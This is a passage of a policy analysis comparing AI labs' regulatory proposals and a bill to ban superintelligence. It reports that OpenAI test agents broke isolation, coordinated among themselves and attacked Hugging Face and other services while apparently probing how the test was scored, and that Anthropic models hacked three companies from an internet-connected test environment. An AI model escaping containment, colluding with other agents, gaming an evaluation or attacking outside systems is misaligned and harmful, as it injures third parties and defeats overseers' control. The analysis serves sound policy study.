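| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Congress sets duties, and labs write their own safety plans | Only in limited cases | Through reports only | Very little | Partly, in its narrower October draft |
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | The body, with the labs' help at first | Only in the compulsory stage | Not normally | Not in the voluntary stage | No sign of one |
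| OpenAI's call for a federal law, September 2026 | Congress and regulators | Left open | Left open | Impossible to tell without thresholds | It named no bill |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Congress or an agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the wait between models | Not yet |

Amodei's proposed waiting period is the clearest case of a rule that would constrain his own company. He is asking Congress to require at least 60 days, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying out 14. His principle on embedded evaluators, by contrast, would mostly ratify what Anthropic already does.

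The strictest proposals in the table have the least support in bills. Altman never followed his request for a license with a bill, and Anthropic's October draft contains neither the waiting period nor a general power over training. Timing partly explains Anthropic's omissions, since Amodei published his principles only on 30 November, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's record, since Altman had three and a half years to follow up on his request.

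### The Hugging Face attack

The difference between a rule on release and a rule on internal use mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

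The agents used two OpenAI models, one an unreleased prototype. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. It later acknowledged that the agents had reached four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

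OpenAI wasn't selling anything when this happened, so a rule that applied only at release would not have affected the test, whatever score it required.

| Scheme | Would it have reached the test? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | No | It examines models before release |
| Anthropic's June framework | Only afterward | Risk reports and perhaps an incident report |
| Anthropic's October draft | Not to stop it | No imminent danger of mass harm on the required scale |
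| OpenAI's 2023 authority, or Altman's license | Yes | Inspections, security standards or license conditions |
| OpenAI's September call | Unclear | It depends on where Congress places the tests |
| Amodei's November principles | Yes | Risk assessment before internal use, embedded evaluators and a power to block |

SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, would also have applied before release. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, although neither would necessarily have kept the agents inside their test environment.

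Even the duty to report might not have covered the attack. Nobody reported an injury or a theft of OpenAI's weights, so under the examples in Anthropic's June framework, the attack would have qualified only if the agents' efforts to get around their controls counted as dangerous deception of their developer. A law should list unauthorized access to someone else's computers as a reportable incident.

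Amodei's waiting period wouldn't have helped, because it allows safety testing to continue, and this was a safety test. The labs' proposed regulations would require many more such tests. An evaluator can't learn whether a model can break into networks without letting it try, and testers may turn off safeguards to see the model's full ability. The regulator would therefore need rules for the tests, much as governments set containment standards for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

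Those rules would have to cover outside testers too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Hiring an independent evaluator reduces conflicts of interest but adds another place from which a model can escape.

Congress responded to OpenAI's incident with several bills. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, so it would not have covered the July test either. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A shutdown would stop an attack only if the developer knew about it, and OpenAI did not trace this one to its own agents until a week after it ended.

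An embedded evaluator might have done more if they had known about the test in advance and been able to question how well OpenAI had isolated the agents. But the evaluators' teams are too small to review every experiment, so the most useful rule would probably be a narrow one requiring independent approval of the containment before a lab tests a highly capable model with its safeguards off.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

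Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the attack as a reason to stop AI development instead of supervising it. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September, the day Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

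After the pause, companies would need federal approval to release an advanced model. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reported that they would also need a federal charter and would have to give federal regulators full access to their premises, computers and workforce. Casar said the bill also bans "AI building AI". People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

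This bill would have covered the July test, since it would have paused work on the prototype and had officials monitor models throughout their development. It would also constrain the labs far more than anything they have proposed, because it would end the project two of them were founded to pursue.

The bill's weakest point is its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' press release describes it as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary that MeriTalk quoted also covers systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman said it might qualify as AGI, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail*. If he was right, the broader wording might ban a model already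 on sale. If the threshold is well above human level, officials would have to identify models approaching it before they reached it.

OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't commented on the bill when NDTV Profit wrote about it in early September. But a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed it in their own names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The engineer, Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

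Amodei in effect rejects the bill in his November essay, where he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's statement of the same day is closer to the bill in principle, because Altman and Brockman accept that there should be a limit on how far AI surpasses humans. Sanders and Casar would put that limit at roughly human level, while OpenAI hasn't said where it should be.

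The bill would bind only American developers at first, although it would require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against foreign projects. Supporters of a ban have to show that other countries would follow, while Amodei has to make the case that his slower race is safe enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks it isn't, and told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

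### Capture, sincerity or politics

Critics on the left and right suspect that the labs want rules they can control. Hot Air quotes a joke that Amodei's essay should be called "We Must Regulate My Competition". When Sanders introduced his bill, he said the country couldn't let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

Companies can capture regulation by asking for burdensome rules that keep newcomers out, or for weak rules that replace stronger ones. The record contains little evidence of the first kind of capture. The state laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, though they could have afforded to comply more easily than a smaller rival. The October draft is good evidence of the second kind, because it would have replaced state rules with a federal power that officials could rarely use.

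Amodei says Anthropic competes to raise standards across the industry. In the November essay, he describes telling new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. He concedes that this "Race to the Top" works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

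If that tension is real, a law is the obvious way to resolve it. InfoCom reported Amodei's argument that a single company can put the public at risk by abandoning its voluntary commitments, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause partly because competitors wouldn't stop. The strongest evidence that Amodei is sincere is that he asked for a longer wait than Anthropic imposes on itself and opposed the ten-year ban on state laws when doing so was unpopular in Washington. But Anthropic's only draft bill left out the limits that would burden it most, which is the strongest evidence against his sincerity.

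A third explanation, which fits OpenAI best, is that the labs ask for whatever the political climate allows. OpenAI asked for licenses when the public had just discovered ChatGPT, warned against pre-approval under a president who disliked regulation, and called for mandatory rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It asked for less in 2025 than in 2023, even though its models had become much more capable, which weakens any claim that it was responding to evidence about the danger.

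Anthropic's requests have mostly grown as its models have become more capable, which fits Amodei's explanation. The exception is the autumn of 2026, when the narrow draft circulated before the November midterms and the much stronger principles came out after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Stanton reported that Democratic leaders had joined calls for an AI bill and that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI". The election can't explain the whole change, because Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, but it may explain why he thought a strong law was worth drafting.

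Google's record is the thinnest of the three. It opposed SB 1047, asked for pre-emption and joined the voluntary schemes. Its boldest proposal came from an executive who has since changed jobs. On that evidence, Google has asked governments to ratify more than to constrain.

Congress will soon give all three labs a chance to show which rules they would accept. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Amodei has promised that one of his top priorities will be passing as much of his five principles as possible. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills anyway, and proposes testing this by writing the law that the essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports it.
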